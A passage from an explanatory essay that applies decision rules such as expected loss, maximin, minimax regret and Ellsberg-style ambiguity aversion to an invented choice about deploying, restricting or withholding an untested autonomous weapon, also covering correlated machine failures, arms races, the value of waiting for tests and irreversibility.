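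The main objection is that there may be very little evidence for the value of *p*. An officer with no idea whether the system will fail might treat the two possibilities as equally likely. Then *p* is 0.5, the expected losses are 110, 52.5 and 50, and the army withholds the system. But she could also have listed three possibilities: the system works in every season, it works only in summer but the campaign takes place in summer, or it fails. If she treats these as equally likely, *p* is 1/3, the expected losses are 80, about 46.7 and 50, and the army chooses restricted use. The recommendation changes because she divided the possibilities differently, although she has learned nothing new about the system. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) argues that without information any choice of probability is arbitrary, and that it is more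 rational to admit this than to pretend otherwise.

Expected loss also does not depend on how much evidence supports the probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses with an untossed coin of unknown bias. A Bayesian may give both a 0.5 chance of heads. An army might arrive at *p* = 0.25 from a long record of comparable systems, or by averaging the guesses of three engineers who said 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5. Either way, the expected losses are 65, 43.75 and 50, so the army chooses restricted use.

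Bayesians can reply that the difference appears later, because one more toss barely changes the estimate for the familiar coin but may change the estimate for the unfamiliar one a lot. That is true, but it gives the army no reason to choose differently today.

### Maximin

Maximin requires no probabilities, because the army simply picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 200 deaths for deployment, 70 for restricted use and 50 for withholding, so the army withholds the system.

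Maximin is attractive because it guarantees that, if the table is right, no more than 50 people will die, whatever the system would have done. It also fits premise 4 closely, since it never accepts a worse possible outcome in exchange for a benefit.

The main objection is that maximin is extremely cautious. Suppose 69 people would die with the existing weapons instead of 50. Maximin still favours withholding, because 69 is less than 70. Compared with restricted use, withholding would then save one life if the system failed and lose 34 if it worked. Maximin would require withholding even if the army believed the chance of failure was one in a million. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, made a similar complaint in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), writing that choosing by maximin alone would mean ignoring any evidence about the probabilities.

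Maximin creates a difficulty for the argument for restraint, which is supposed to weaken as the evidence improves. No number of clean trials rules out failure, so an army that follows maximin will withhold the system even after three million of them. The section on the precautionary principle covers proposals to limit maximin to cases where such caution is reasonable.

The army also has to decide which outcomes are too unlikely to list. Existing weapons can cause disasters as well, such as a shell hitting a crowded shelter. If the army lists every disaster it can imagine for the new system but only typical results for the old weapons, it has favoured the old weapons before applying any decision rule.

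### Minimax regret

Regret here is the number of lives the army could have saved by choosing the best option in hindsight. If the system behaves as tested, deployment is the best option, with 20 deaths. Restricted use then has a regret of 35 − 20 = 15, and withholding has a regret of 50 − 20 = 30. If the system fails, withholding is the best option, with 50 deaths. Deployment then has a regret of 200 − 50 = 150, and restricted use has a regret of 70 − 50 = 20.

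| Option | Regret if it behaves as tested | Regret if it fails | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| Restricted use | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Withhold | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Minimax regret selects restricted use, the option with the lowest figure in the last column. Like maximin, the rule needs no probabilities, but it counts the deaths that a working system would have prevented. An army that withholds a good system has made a serious mistake, even though no malfunction has occurred.

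One weakness of the rule is that adding an option nobody wants can change the result. Suppose a staff officer suggests keeping the existing weapons and spending the system's budget on decoys, because the enemy's drones rely on the same kind of network. If such networks fail in new situations, the decoys work and only 30 people die. Otherwise, the decoys are useless and 60 die.

The best result in the case of failure is now 30 deaths instead of 50. The highest regrets become 170 for deployment, 40 for restricted use, 30 for withholding and 40 for the decoys. The army switches from restricted use to withholding, although it has rejected the decoys and the losses from its original three options are unchanged.

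This looks irrational because the regret rule violates what Ellsberg calls complete ordering, the requirement that the ranking of two options not depend on what else is available. But *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring 2009) argues that people facing unknown probabilities should aim for robust choices, and that robustness legitimately depends on context. Someone who accepts this could say that the decoy plan showed that more lives could possibly be saved, and that restricted use therefore falls further short of what is possible. Even so, a planner who wanted a particular answer could get it by adding options to the briefing.

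### Ellsberg's urns

Maximin and minimax regret do not use probabilities, while minimizing expected loss requires exact ones. Ellsberg thought many real cases lie between these extremes, and he used two urn problems to argue this.

In one problem, a player bets on a colour and wins $100 if she draws a ball of that colour from an urn. There are two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. She doesn't know how many of each colour are in Urn I, but she knows that Urn II contains exactly 50 of each. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but with either colour they would rather draw from Urn II.

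No set of probabilities fits these choices. If a player prefers Urn II for red because she thinks red is more likely there, she must think black is less likely there, and so should prefer Urn I for black. Knight had considered almost the same comparison and concluded that a person who did not know the proportions would have to treat the colours as equally likely. Ellsberg found that people did not feel obliged to. Many still preferred Urn II even when it held 49 balls of the winning colour and 51 of the other.

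The other problem uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Players choose between two bets, and then between two more:

| | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 2 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 4 | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. But bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with an extra $100 if the ball is yellow. This addition is the same for both, so it should not change which one a player prefers. Savage made this requirement an axiom and named it the sure-thing principle. Preferring bet 1 implies believing that red is more likely than black, and preferring bet 4 implies believing that black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow. Subtracting the chance of yellow from both sides of the second comparison makes black more likely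 than red, which contradicts the first.

When Ellsberg gave people time to reconsider, a number of sophisticated people kept their answers. He reported that Savage himself was one of them. Maximin and minimax regret cannot explain the pattern either, because all four bets have the same best and worst outcomes, and the highest regret is the same within each pair. Ellsberg proposed that people respond to ambiguity, his term for how scarce, unreliable or conflicting their information is.

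Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe ambiguity aversion as ubiquitous in the real world. However, in some experiments with losses instead of gains, people preferred the unknown odds, and the army is choosing among losses. The urn problems also involve a person's own money. They show that many thoughtful people treat unknown probabilities as a reason to hold back, but they don't establish that a general should do the same when other people's lives are at stake.

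### A range of probabilities

If an army cannot justify a single value of *p*, it may still be able to justify a range. It can then calculate each option's highest expected loss over that range and choose the option for which this figure is lowest. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rule a formal basis in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989).

Suppose the army's engineers agree that *p* lies somewhere between 0.02 and 0.3. If some of them later persuade the rest that it could be as high as 0.5, the range becomes 0.02 to 0.5. The expected losses at these values are:

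| Option | *p* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 23.6 | 74 | 110 |
| Restricted use | 35.7 | 45.5 | 52.5 |
| Withhold | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If *p* is between 0.02 and 0.3, the highest expected losses are 74 for deploying, 45.5 for restricted use and 50 for withholding, so the army chooses restricted use. If the range extends to 0.5, they are 110, 52.5 and 50, so the army withholds the system, as it does whenever the top of the range is above 0.43. If the engineers could show that *p* was no higher than 0.08, the losses would be 34.4, 37.8 and 50, and the army would deploy it.

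The rule also fits the choices people usually make in Ellsberg's single urn. Bet 1, on red, has a 1/3 chance of winning, while bet 2, on black, might have none, so bet 1 has the better worst case. Bet 4 also has a better worst case than bet 3, because its chance of winning is known to be 2/3, while bet 3's might be only 1/3.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as though she were following this rule with some set of probabilities. One axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires a person who is indifferent between two options to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because mixing is a way to hedge. Another, weaker than the usual independence condition, requires her preference between two options to stay the same when she mixes each with the same certain outcome, but not necessarily when she mixes each with the same gamble. The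 theorem does not determine which set of probabilities an army should use. Engineers and commanders have to choose it, and the decision may depend on whether they include one pessimistic colleague's estimate.

Only the top of the range affected the army's decision, because no option in this example becomes safer as *p* rises. A Bayesian might object that the army is in effect assuming that *p* is 0.3 or 0.5. Ellsberg distinguished this kind of conservatism from pessimism, because a conservative person does not expect the worst. And in his urn example, no single assumption reproduces the rule, because the worst case for a bet on black is an urn with no black balls, while the worst case for a bet on red or yellow is an urn with no yellow balls.

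Ellsberg's rule is less strict. It considers both the best estimate and the worst case in the range, and gives the best estimate more weight the more confident the army is in it. If that confidence is *c*, a number from 0 to 1, the army scores each option as *c* × (expected loss at the best estimate) + (1 − *c*) × (highest expected loss in the range), and picks the option with the lowest score.

With a best estimate of 0.08, a range from 0.02 to 0.5 and *c* = 0.75, the scores are:

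- Deploy: 0.75 × 34.4 + 0.25 × 110 = 53.3
- Restricted use: 0.75 × 37.8 + 0.25 × 52.5 ≈ 41.5
- Withhold: 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 50 = 50

Under Ellsberg's rule, the army restricts the system. It would withhold the system only if *c* fell below about 0.17, and deploy it only if *c* rose above about 0.94. The rule therefore leads to restricted use over most levels of confidence, whereas the strict range rule led to withholding for the same range.

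Choosing the range that looks safest, 0 to 1, turns the rule into maximin, because the highest expected losses are then the worst outcomes. That range also never narrows in response to evidence, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as belief inertia. Suppose that systems which would work in the campaign pass a test three times as often as systems which would fail. A pass then lowers a *p* of 0.5 to 0.25 and a *p* of 0.9 to 0.75, but it leaves a *p* of 1 at 1, and the range still contains every value from 0 to 1. An army that wants its objection to remain open to evidence has to exclude the extremes from the start, and it needs grounds for doing so.

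The width of the range of probabilities can reasonably depend on the stakes. Hill (2018) defends a rule for policy under severe uncertainty in which the decision depends partly on how confident one is in one's beliefs. Ellsberg imagined a cautious person who would act on her best guess when betting pennies but would want to know more when the stakes were high. An army might accept a narrow range for software that schedules repairs and insist on a wider one for a weapon. The gravity of the harm (premise 3) would then affect both the number of lives entered in the table and how much doubt the army takes into account.

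Any such rule favours the option with the better-known odds, which is usually the current practice. Ellsberg noticed this bias and warned that confidence in familiar methods may come from overlooking their dangers. In the example, the rule recommends withholding for the wider range only because the table gives the expected loss from withholding as exactly 50 lives. If the existing weapons might lead to anywhere from 40 to 60 deaths, their highest expected loss is 60, and the rule recommends restricted use, whose highest expected loss is 52.5.

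### Whether it is rational to avoid unknown probabilities

Ellsberg anticipated the Bayesian reply that a cautious person seems to count the bad possibilities twice, once in her best estimate and again when she gives them extra weight. His cautious person answers that she knows her best estimate rests on little evidence. She therefore prefers an option that will do tolerably well across the whole range, provided that it gives up little if the estimate is right.

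Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, object that this attitude leads to absurd behaviour when people make several decisions in a row. In their example, which uses Ellsberg's single urn, a player who dislikes ambiguity plans to bet on black or yellow instead of red or yellow. Before she commits to black or red, somebody offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins either way. If it isn't, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black is between 0 and 2/3. Judging by the worst case, she would switch to red, against her original plan. If she foresees this, she will refuse the information, and might pay not to hear it.

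She could avoid the problem by sticking to her plan, but then money she has already spent can affect her choices. Suppose she wins $10 for correctly guessing red or black, and she can pay $3 to also win $10 if the ball is yellow. She pays and plans to guess black, but if the price had been $4, she would have declined and planned to guess red. Yet once she knows that the ball is not yellow, she faces the same choice between red and black whether or not she paid.

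The refusal of information damages the argument for restraint more than the other result does. Under premise 5, the army should wait, presumably for better evidence, and a rule that can lead people to avoid evidence is an odd reason to wait for it. But the absurd results come from combining the rule with a particular way of handling later choices, and they do not arise in a single decision like the army's. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that they reflect basic trade-offs that naturally accompany ambiguity.

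The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related problem, raised by the philosopher Adam Elga, about two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses 10 if the coin lands heads and wins 15 if it lands tails, and the other does the reverse. A person who judges each bet separately by its worst expected result would turn down both, even though together they guarantee a profit of 5. An army that assesses learning systems one at a time could make the same mistake by rejecting two drones, one of which fails only in fog and the other only in clear weather. Elga concluded that people should assign exact probabilities rather than ranges. Critics replied that some decision rules for ranges forbid turning down both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction.

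Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's results as a misapplied habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged it, so people learn to be wary, and they stay wary in an experiment where nobody is cheating. On this view, avoiding unknown odds is a mistake in the experiment but a rational response where an opponent can manipulate the odds. Their position therefore leaves more room for restraint than it first appears to.

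An enemy in war can look for the situations in which a system fails. This is a good reason to use a more cautious estimate of *p* than one based on the test results alone. But it doesn't justify using maximin unless the enemy can cause the failure whenever it likes, and it is a much weaker reason for caution when a system's unfamiliar situations come mainly from the weather.

Neither side has fully made its case. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. An army with an unfamiliar system has to answer both questions. BSPS's *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* reports that the two approaches generally lead to the same behaviour once there is enough evidence. The dispute therefore matters most for new systems, where there is little evidence.

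### The effect of leaving out restricted use

The result can depend on the available options as well as the decision rule. Public arguments about learning systems often consider only two options, using them or not using them. The next table shows what the army would do with and without a third option, restricted use.

| Rule | With restricted use available | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss, *p* = 0.05 | Deploy | Deploy |
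| Expected loss, *p* = 0.2 | Restricted use | Withhold |
| Expected loss, *p* = 0.5 | Withhold | Withhold |
| Maximin | Withhold | Withhold |
| Minimax regret | Restricted use | Withhold |
| Range from 0.02 to 0.3 | Restricted use | Withhold |
| Range from 0.02 to 0.5 | Withhold | Withhold |

If restricted use is left out, withholding is the best option in every row but one, which may be why it looks like the obvious response to uncertainty. Leaving out restricted use can also favour deployment. With only two options, an army minimising expected loss would deploy whenever *p* is below about 0.17, the point where 20 + 180*p* = 50. It would therefore deploy at *p* = 0.13, where it would have chosen restrictions if they were available.

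Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify withholding the system. Someone who relies on premise 4 has to defend a decision rule and, if the rule uses probabilities, a value or range for *p*. They also have to show that restricted use is unavailable or would not work well enough.

That last task may be easier than it looks in the example, because the figure of 70 deaths assumes that the restrictions hold when the system fails. If they do not, more people could die. Under minimax regret, restricted use is better than withholding only if a failure would kill fewer than 80 people, because above that its highest regret exceeds 30. For the range 0.02 to 0.3, the limit is 85. Good evidence that deaths would stay below such a limit is easier to get for the open sea than for a town.

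## What withholding costs and when waiting for evidence pays

If the army in the invented campaign withholds a system that would have worked, 50 people die instead of 20. The case against withholding starts with those 30 extra deaths. An army without the new system keeps fighting, and its soldiers and older weapons also kill people by mistake.

### The case for deploying now

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), argues that robots could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers commit crimes because they want revenge, have unclear orders, or are young and badly trained. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait to see whether a man in a doorway is holding a rifle or a broom, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. Arkin also thinks robots could avoid the human habit of fitting new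 information to existing beliefs under stress. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In his contribution to *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, in *Communications of the ACM*, he called the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable".

The philosopher Vincent Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, adds that robots do not rape, and that their data records would help investigators establish who was responsible for a wrongful killing. He expects robots to make some errors because they lack common sense, but he doesn't think this rules them out. Regulators license drugs knowing that a few patients will suffer serious side effects, but not which ones, because patients as a group do better with the drug. This directly challenges premise 4, that one should not risk grave harm under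 uncertainty for the benefit on offer. But regulators license a drug only after trials, and a defender of restraint asks armies to wait for much the same thing.

Delay can also kill an army's own soldiers and the civilians it protects. A base without an automatic gun to stop incoming rockets will lose people the gun would have saved. Even Frank Sauer, a political scientist who wants binding rules to keep weapons under human control, accepts in *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) that autonomous defence against incoming munitions protects soldiers' lives.

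*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that a state has a duty to deploy an autonomous weapon once it follows the law of war as well as human-operated systems, such as remotely piloted drones, do on average. Fewer pilots and soldiers would then suffer psychological harm or bear the moral burden of killing.

### Evidence that machines would do better

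Governments make similar claims. In the week after 4 September 2026, at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's review conference, Russia said autonomous weapons have big advantages that can "significantly reduce the negative impact of their use", and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. The remarks appear in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, so the wording may be inexact. Russia cited no tests or figures. It also has an interest in the matter, since Sauer names it among the states working to make weapons more autonomous.

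Arkin's laboratory built a prototype and tested it only in simulation. He thinks robots could outperform soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily", and an earlier article of his presents better-than-human performance as a hypothesis. In 2013 he opposed an outright ban as premature but supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards. He therefore accepted something close to premise 5, even though he thinks such weapons could save civilian lives.

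CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), a study by an American defence research organisation, concludes that the common concerns involve little real risk of civilian casualties or friendly fire, partly because a weapon is only one part of a larger process for using force. That is reassuring if people elsewhere in the process would catch the weapon's mistakes, but less so as machines take over more of the steps. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* warns that computers may reduce human error but make new types of mistake, which people in the process may not know to look for.

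A fair comparison of soldiers and machines would test both in the same engagements with the same information. Neither Arkin nor Müller reports one. Raw field records could mislead, because an army would presumably give machines the easier jobs. Suppose a machine selects the wrong target in 1% of engagements at sea and 8% in towns, while soldiers do so in 2% and 5%. If 90% of the machine's engagements are at sea, its overall error rate is 1.7%. If 80% of the soldiers' engagements are in towns, their overall rate is 4.4%. The machine has the lower overall rate, but an army that used it in place of soldiers in towns would hit more civilians.

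The number of wrong targets an army hits depends on how many attacks it carries out as well as its error rate per attack. Sauer notes that autonomy could let one person run dozens or even hundreds of weapons. If the error rate halved but an army carried out three times as many attacks, it would hit 50% more wrong targets.

According to Müller, whether autonomous weapons will comply with the law of war is an empirical question. Nobody can answer it on the present evidence, and this is as much a problem for people who assume soldiers are safer as it is for Russia.

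### Equal averages and shared flaws

Soldiers and machines can carry very different risks even if a fair comparison finds that they make the same number of errors on average. The standard in the Blog of the APA implies that the state should deploy the machines given that result.

If 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target in an operation, independently of one another, the expected number of errors is 10. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. Fewer than one operation in 500 would have more than 20 errors.

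In another case, 1,000 copies of one machine replace the soldiers. The copies share a flaw that has a 1% chance of showing up in the operation, and if it does, every copy attacks the wrong target. The expected number of errors is still 10, but the standard deviation is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99, because the machines make either no errors or 1,000.

After ten operations the soldiers would have made about 100 errors, and there would be a 90% chance that the machines had made none, so anyone who compared the two records would nearly always prefer the machines.

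Identical aircraft have failed together. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the American think tank CNAS, describes eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the International Date Line, all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew about the date line, but testers had not discovered how it would affect the software. Scharre concludes that a military should consider the damage that all the copies of a weapon in use could do together.

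Soldiers' errors are not fully independent either, since one false intelligence report can mislead a whole unit. If *n* is the number of soldiers or machines, *q* is each one's chance of error and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of their errors, the number of errors has variance (the square of the standard deviation) *nq*(1 − *q*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. The formula gives the figure for independent soldiers when *ρ* is 0 and for identical machines when *ρ* is 1. The table adds two cases in between.

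| Force of 1,000 | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers who err independently | 10 | 3 |
| Soldiers whose errors have a correlation of 0.01 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten types of machine, 100 copies of each, with separate flaws | 10 | 31 |
| Copies of one machine | 10 | 99 |

Buying several types of machine therefore helps, but each type would need its own tests, and networks that different companies trained on the same images might share the same gaps.

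An army that counts every error equally and minimises expected loss has no reason to prefer soldiers just because the machines have a larger standard deviation. It has a reason if harm grows faster than the number of errors. Ten mistaken attacks on a neighbour's border posts might end with an apology, while a thousand in one morning might start a war. If that war would kill another 5,000 people, it adds 1% × 5,000 = 50 expected deaths if the army uses machines and almost none if it uses soldiers.

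Engineers can correct a shared flaw in every copy of a system at once, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers individually. But somebody has to stop the machines first. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) recounts how the highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in 2003. As Defense One (2015) points out, Patriot's operators could physically reach the system and disable it. A malfunctioning weapon out of their reach could have kept firing until it ran out of ammunition.

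How long people have to stop a weapon depends on its design. Scharre compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it. Each weapon can destroy only one target, but the Harpy has far longer to find a wrong target. An army could also have many Harpies in the air before it noticed the first mistake.

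### If a rival deploys first

Waiting puts armed forces at a greater disadvantage if the enemy doesn't wait. Although Sauer favours regulation, he explains why armed forces find autonomy so hard to give up. A weapon that needs no radio link keeps working when the enemy jams communications, and it reacts without the delay of remote control. States could give up blinding lasers with little military loss because few armies needed them, but autonomy could improve many kinds of weapon.

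Suppose a rival's new weapons raise the deaths from withholding in the loss table from 50 to 65 and leave the other figures unchanged. An army that minimises expected loss would then withhold the system only if the probability of failure, *p*, was above about 0.86, rather than 0.43. It would still switch from full deployment to restricted use when *p* rose above about 0.10. In this example, the rival's weapons strengthen the case for restricted use over withholding, but not the case for full deployment over restricted use.

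The rival can reason in the same way. The next table gives invented figures for each side's expected deaths, with the army's first.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Army waits** | 40, 40 | 70, 30 |
| **Army deploys** | 30, 70 | 60, 60 |

The army loses fewer people by deploying, whatever the rival does: 30 instead of 40 if the rival waits, and 60 instead of 70 if the rival deploys. The same is true for the rival, so both deploy and lose 60 people each, although they would have lost only 40 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

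The result depends on how well the untested systems work. If they are so unreliable that each side loses 75 people when both deploy, an army whose rival has deployed loses fewer people, 70, by waiting. The rival's decision therefore justifies deployment only if the army has reason to think its own system will help, and the army doesn't yet know whether it will.

A treaty could resolve the dilemma if each side could check that the other was complying, but no such treaty is close. In November 2026 the members of the CCW agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). So an army deciding now cannot count on a treaty to restrain its rivals.

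A state that deploys first cannot count on a long lead. Sauer expects autonomy to spread quickly because people can copy software at almost no cost, hackers can steal it, and technology companies and universities do most of the innovation. This reduces the advantage of deploying first, but it also means that one country's restraint would not keep the technology from others.

### Escalation and rushed testing

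Sauer argues that the strategic and ethical risks of unregulated autonomy far outweigh the short-term military gains. One of these risks is accidental escalation between automated systems. He cites a RAND Corporation war game in which players set their forces to "full auto" to show resolve. In one case the systems used force in a situation nobody had anticipated, and the conflict escalated without the players intending it. A single case in a war game shows that such escalation can happen, but not how often it would.

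He also claims that humans are "more resistant to mass error than machines", and gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. The calculation with 1,000 copies supports the general claim. Petrov's case is weaker evidence, because the human crew of the Vincennes misread what they saw.

Other work describes pressures that build before fighting starts. Altmann and Sauer, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), expect autonomous weapons to spread easily and make crises less stable. Sauer also wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016) that these weapons create new possibilities for surprise attacks that disarm the other side. A government that fears such an attack has a reason to strike first.

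A race also gives both sides a reason to cut testing short. If the hurry raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.2, the expected loss from full deployment rises from 38 deaths to 56, above the 50 expected from keeping the existing weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions that make autonomy necessary, such as jammed communications, are also those in which the fragility of current models is most dangerous and no human can step in. If the paper is right, less testing is especially dangerous.

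These dangers are hard to weigh against the military benefit, and Sauer quantifies neither. In the invented campaign with *p* at 0.1, full deployment saves 12 lives on average compared with withholding. If deployment also raised the chance of a war that would kill 10,000 people by 0.12 percentage points, that benefit would disappear; if it lowered the chance by the same amount, the benefit would double. Nobody can measure changes that small in the probability of war, so the answer depends on general views about deterrence and escalation. Müller accepts that autonomous weapons make war more likely in the short run, but he thinks the difference from remotely controlled weapons is minimal.

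Sauer also does not argue for withholding every learning system. He objects to unrestricted autonomy, used in all kinds of weapons against any target, including people. He accepts a restricted use, in which a frigate's missile defence acts autonomously for brief periods at sea.

### How long a test is worth waiting for

Delay is worth its cost only if the army learns something that could change its decision. The loss table makes it possible to calculate how long a wait is worthwhile. With *p* at 0.1, full deployment has an expected loss of 38 deaths, slightly better than the 38.5 for restricted use. Suppose a perfect test could show whether the system will work in this campaign. There is a 90% chance that the army would learn that it works, deploy it and lose 20 people, and a 10% chance that it would learn that it fails, withhold it and lose 50. The expected loss with the test is:

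0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23

An instant test would therefore save 15 lives on average. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information.

A real test takes time, and people die while the army waits. Let *t* be the share of the campaign that the test takes, and assume that deaths occur at a steady rate. If the army fights with its existing weapons until the result arrives, waiting is better than deploying for the whole campaign when:

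50*t* + 23(1 − *t*) < 38

This gives *t* < 15/27, or about 56%. In a 100-day campaign, the army should be willing to wait up to about 55 days for the result. If it uses the system under restrictions in the meantime, 38.5 replaces 50 and the limit rises to 15/15.5, or about 97%. Restricted use is almost as good as full deployment at this value of *p*, so the army gives up very little by waiting.

The limit depends heavily on how likely the system is to fail.

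| Probability of failure | Best choice without a test | Expected deaths without a test | Expected deaths with a perfect, instant test | Longest worthwhile wait with existing weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Deploy | 23.6 | 20.6 | 10% of the campaign |
| 0.1 | Deploy | 38 | 23 | 56% |
| 0.3 | Restricted use | 45.5 | 29 | 79% |
| 0.5 | Withhold | 50 | 35 | No limit |

In the last row, the army would withhold the system anyway, so it loses nothing by waiting for the test result. A long wait is a mistake in the first row, because the test would probably only confirm what the army already believed.

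Waiting is worthwhile for less time when the enemy has already deployed. If withholding then leads to 65 deaths, the longest worthwhile wait at *p* = 0.1 falls from 56% to 33%. If the system is in restricted use during the wait, the limit stays at about 96%.

Real tests are not perfect. Suppose a test passes every system that would work but catches only half of those that would fail. The army then deploys a working system 90% of the time, withholds a failing one 5% of the time and deploys a failing one 5% of the time:

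0.9 × 20 + 0.05 × 50 + 0.05 × 200 = 30.5

The limit for waiting with existing weapons falls to 7.5/19.5, or about 38%.

False alarms also make a test less valuable. If a test flags every failing system but also a third of the working ones, a flagged system has a 25% chance of failing, and the best response is to restrict its use. The expected loss is then 29.5, and the limit is about 41%.

A test that every system passes, good or bad, gives the army no useful information. The army would deploy whatever the result, so its expected loss stays at 38, and waiting with the existing weapons only adds deaths. More trials in familiar conditions can be almost as uninformative if the doubt is about new situations. A defender of restraint who asks for time therefore needs to name the test, explain what result would change the decision, and say roughly when that result will be available.

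### Deployment, defeat and choices that cannot be undone

These limits assume that an army that deploys now is committed for the whole campaign. If it could deploy the system, test it at the same time and withdraw it without penalty if the results were bad, waiting with the existing weapons would never be the better choice at *p* = 0.1. During the test, the army would lose people at a rate of 38 per campaign instead of 50, and afterwards it would be in the same position as if it had waited. The case for waiting therefore depends on how hard deployment is to reverse.

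The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed this kind of choice by asking whether to develop a natural area when nobody knows how valuable it will turn out to be. People cannot restore a valley once a dam has flooded it, but if they leave it alone they can still build the dam later. If they expect to learn more about the valley's value, preserving it has an extra benefit, because they can act on what they learn. This benefit is a form of option value, and even someone who is not averse to risk should count it. Claude Henry (1974), in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed independently that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

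Suppose that in the campaign *p* is 0.1 and the army will learn halfway through whether the system works. If the army withholds the system until then, then deploys it only if it works, it expects to lose 25 people in the first half and 11.5 in the second, or 36.5 in all. If it deployed the system at the halfway point whatever it had learned, it would expect to lose 25 + 19 = 44. Acting on what it learns therefore saves an expected 7.5 lives.

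If deploying at the start is irreversible, it leads to 38 deaths, so waiting is slightly better. If the army can withdraw the system at the halfway point, deploying at the start leads to 19 + 11.5 = 30.5 deaths and is clearly better than waiting. An army that never considered what it might learn would compare 38 with 50 and deploy in both cases.

An army can easily stop launching a weapon or switch off its software, but this helps much less if most of the harm comes at once. If a shared flaw causes nearly all of the 200 deaths in one morning, the army learns of the flaw only after those people have died. Some effects also outlast the weapon's use. The army may have scrapped its older weapons and dismissed the crews who knew how to use them. Rivals who armed in response may not disarm, and a war that a malfunction started may continue after the army switches the system off.

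A lost war can be at least as hard to reverse. A country that withholds a weapon and is then conquered cannot undo the defeat once the test results arrive. Arrow and Fisher's valley is different because leaving it alone rules out no later choice. In the halfway example, waiting was better than irreversible deployment by only 1.5 lives. If defeat would kill another 1,000 people, waiting would lose that advantage if it raised the chance of defeat by 0.15 percentage points.

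The answer therefore depends on the country's situation. A country at peace loses nobody in combat while it waits, though it may give up some deterrence. It can also buy the system, train with it and keep testing it, so that its forces could deploy it quickly in an emergency. A country fighting a distant war that it could survive losing also has good reason to wait for a useful test. For a country close to being overrun, defeat is probably harder to reverse than the use of a short-range weapon that its operators can switch off. But that reasoning would not justify giving an untested system control of nuclear weapons, since a failure there could be even harder to recover from than defeat.

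## What the precautionary principle adds

The precautionary principle holds that a threat of serious harm can justify protective action before science has established the harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives cases like asbestos as one motive for the principle. Governments disregarded the possible dangers of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and by the time scientists established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. A defender of restraint can cite the principle to support premise 4, that one should not risk grave harm under uncertainty. The principle seems to offer a reason to hold back that doesn't require a figure for *p*, the probability that the system fails.

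### A weak and a strong wording

The philosopher Neil Manson (2002) found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle: how bad the possible harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what remedy decision-makers should apply when both thresholds are met. For example, a cook might throw out a pot of mussels (the remedy) because a few smell odd (the evidence) and the pot could cause food poisoning (the harm).

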